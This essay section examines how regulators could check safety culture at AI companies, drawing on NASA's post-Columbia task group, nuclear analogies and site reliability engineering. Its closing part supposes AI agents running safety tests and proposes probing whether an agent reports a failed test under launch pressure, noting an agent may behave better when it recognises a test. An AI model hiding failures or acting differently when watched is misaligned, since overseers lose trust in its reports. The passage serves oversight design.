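Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, an outside task group checked whether NASA had made the 15 safety improvements that the accident investigators wanted first. It found that NASA had completed 12, according to Kestenbaum (2005), and its co-chair Richard Covey thought the agency was accepting risk appropriately. But seven members wrote that the effort as a whole "was not effectively led or managed", as quoted in Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005).

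The *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen et al., 2005) accepted that many improvements were real and often significant. But it also described several forms of paper compliance, in which an organisation produces the right documents but keeps making decisions as it did before. The table pairs some of the report's examples with what an inspector might find at an AI company.

| At NASA | At an AI company | How to detect it |
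|---|---|---|
| Mandatory targets became "goals" when they proved difficult | A limit in the framework becomes an "aim" just before a launch | Compare dated versions of the framework |
| Teams wrote plans after the work had begun | Testers write the test plan after seeing the results | Compare the plan's first saved version with the first test run |
| A project listed gaps in a "limitations document" to avoid asking for waivers | Failed tests move to an appendix of "known limitations" | Count the failures in the logs, then the formal exceptions |
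| A document listed risks as "accepted" without reasons, authors or signatures | A launch approval accepts a risk without explanation | Ask who accepted it and what would have made them refuse |

The most revealing example came from a certification review in February 2005, when a senior programme manager said that items "don't have to be certified to fly". Nobody objected, although more senior people were in the room. The seven members made their observations with hindsight, and most of the task group did not join them. But they said they had seen such behaviour many times, and they finished writing before the launch, so its outcome could not have influenced them.

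Kroll and colleagues warn that large numbers of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none. An investigator needs traceability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the decision or requirement behind it. An inspector could ask the second AI company for the last three launch decisions that changed because of a risk review. If the company has two hundred pages of reviews but no such decision, the reviews are probably for show.

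A test record with too few failures can also be suspicious. Suppose that across the industry, one in ten final safety tests fails the first time. A company with typical models would pass 60 independent tests in a row only about once in 550 attempts (0.9 to the sixtieth power). An inspector would have good reason to check the logs of a company that reported such a record, though the company may just have better models than its rivals.

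### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

An AI company could object that most of this evidence comes from technologies very different from its own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons, treaties and power plants. The usual objections to the comparison are that software is hard to monitor, AI develops faster, private companies lead the work and there is no consensus on the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies aren't closely alike, for instance as a warning about what won't work.

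The works on domestic safety regulation, which are the most relevant to safety culture, are fairly new and mostly optimistic. However, Hatz included only works that explicitly drew on nuclear experience and made recommendations for AI, so writers who consider the comparison worthless were unlikely to be among the 43.

Her point about warnings applies well to culture rules, since a clause as vague as Norway's would be just as unclear to an AI company. Evidence that a programme worked is harder to transfer, because its success may have depended on conditions that AI companies lack.

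### Differences that weaken a culture requirement

Nuclear engineers broadly agree on what they are trying to prevent, and they have decades of leaks, shutdowns and near misses to learn from. At an AI company, the engineer's manager may sincerely believe anyone could find the toxic-gas instructions in a library. If he overrules her for that reason, he is disagreeing about the risk rather than suppressing bad news. An inspector would struggle to tell the difference without an agreed standard.

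Fast growth makes culture change harder to measure. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 85% say they are comfortable raising concerns. It doubles in size within a year, and 95% of the new staff, who have not yet had to object to anything, say the same. The score rises to 90% although nobody has changed their mind. AI companies' products change just as quickly, whereas a reactor's design stays much the same for decades. A fall in failed tests at an AI company may therefore only mean that it has a new model or new tests.

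Competition discourages caution, because an AI company that delays a launch on its own may lose customers to a rival. Airlines compete too, but when a regulator grounds a type of aircraft, every airline that flies it has to stop. The Swedish study lists the need for equal conditions of competition among the factors that limit soft regulation. A binding rule for every large developer would reduce this problem much more than a voluntary code that Meta can refuse to sign.

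Pay in shares gives ordinary staff at AI companies a financial stake in the release date. An engineer on a fixed salary at a nuclear plant loses little if a restart slips by a week. A tester who holds many shares in her AI company may lose money if she reports a result that delays a release, and changing the executives' bonus formula would not alter that.

A nuclear operator needs a regulator's licence before it can run a reactor. The restrictions on Boeing and Wells Fargo relied on a similar kind of ongoing control by regulators, but an AI company in the EU can release a model without a regulator's permission.

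Unions also matter. The 2018 review credits union cooperation with helping Clear Signal for Action, and the absence of some unions hurt Safe-2-Safer. Norway's elected safety delegates are well placed to notice when a procedure exists only on paper. AI testers rarely have such representatives. The ability to leave may partly substitute for them, since Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose their employer and do move when they think a company isn't serious about safety. But that gives contractors little protection, and each departure leaves the company with one fewer expert to object.

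### Why AI may need the requirement more

The researcher David Manheim argues that AI companies will not develop a safety culture unaided, for several reasons:

- A safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, which AI lacks.
- People pay attention to dangers they meet every day or might suffer from themselves, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others.
- Other industries keep their culture alive through routines such as checklists and drills, which suit familiar hazards better than new ones.
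- AI took its habits from academia, where few people consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed.
- Companies are not hiring people who care about safety culture, and managers can't build one without them.

The second point may be the strongest. A pilot who ignores a fault may die with her passengers, but nobody at the second AI company would breathe the gas. The claim that the risks lie in the future is partly out of date, since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, but most of the direct harm still fell on outsiders.

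Manheim suggests that routines of risk analysis, audits and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) could take the place of checklists. He expects audits to help most at companies that already care about safety. At companies that don't, audits may at least make that common knowledge.

The speed of change in AI is another reason to want a culture requirement. A regulator can tell an airline how often to inspect a bolt, because the bolt will be the same next year. It can't write an equally exact rule for a model with abilities that nobody has seen yet. Safety therefore depends more on the judgement of whoever first sees an odd result, and on whether that person reports it. The effects of culture are hardest to measure in these cases, where detailed rules are hardest to write and culture matters most.

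### Culture as a tool

Kroll and colleagues agree that AI companies can learn from older disasters, but they warn against treating culture as a tool. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they criticise engineers who talk about culture as if it were an operating system to install. In their view, culture only makes some actions possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. The override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

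They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was a formality. A rule requiring every AI company to appoint an official sceptic might therefore produce little more than an extra sign-off before launch.

This argument counts strongly against buying a programme like NASA's and expecting a new culture in six months, but less against rules on who may approve a launch and when. The paper's most encouraging example is such a rule. Large internet companies keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service meant to work 99.9% of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, engineers can hold back new features. Executives can often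 overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and afterwards reviews what happened.

The software industry therefore already knows how to delay a launch because of a limit agreed in advance. The engineer's limit of one in a hundred could work the same way if raising it required a review that executives would rather avoid. But an outage costs the company money immediately, while a dangerous answer may cost it nothing. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

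### When AI agents do the work

AI agents are doing a growing share of the work at AI companies. An agent could run the toxic-gas test, rerun it and write the summary. Staff surveys would not cover it, and it would have no career to worry about. The engineer might supervise twenty such agents and see only their summaries.

According to Kroll and colleagues, people who merely back up an automated system tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing, and they often take the blame when it fails. After an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's automated system had also failed to identify the victim. A company could similarly blame its last human tester for a failure because that person had signed off.

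AI agents could also make tone at the top easier to check. A company has to express its priorities in the training and instructions it gives them, and an inspector can read the instructions. If the chief executive wants every test to pass by a deadline, someone may have to write that into the instructions. An inspector could give an agent the same failed test a hundred times, each time two days before an invented launch, and count how often it reports the failure. The agent may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, much as people do when assessors sit in on their meetings.
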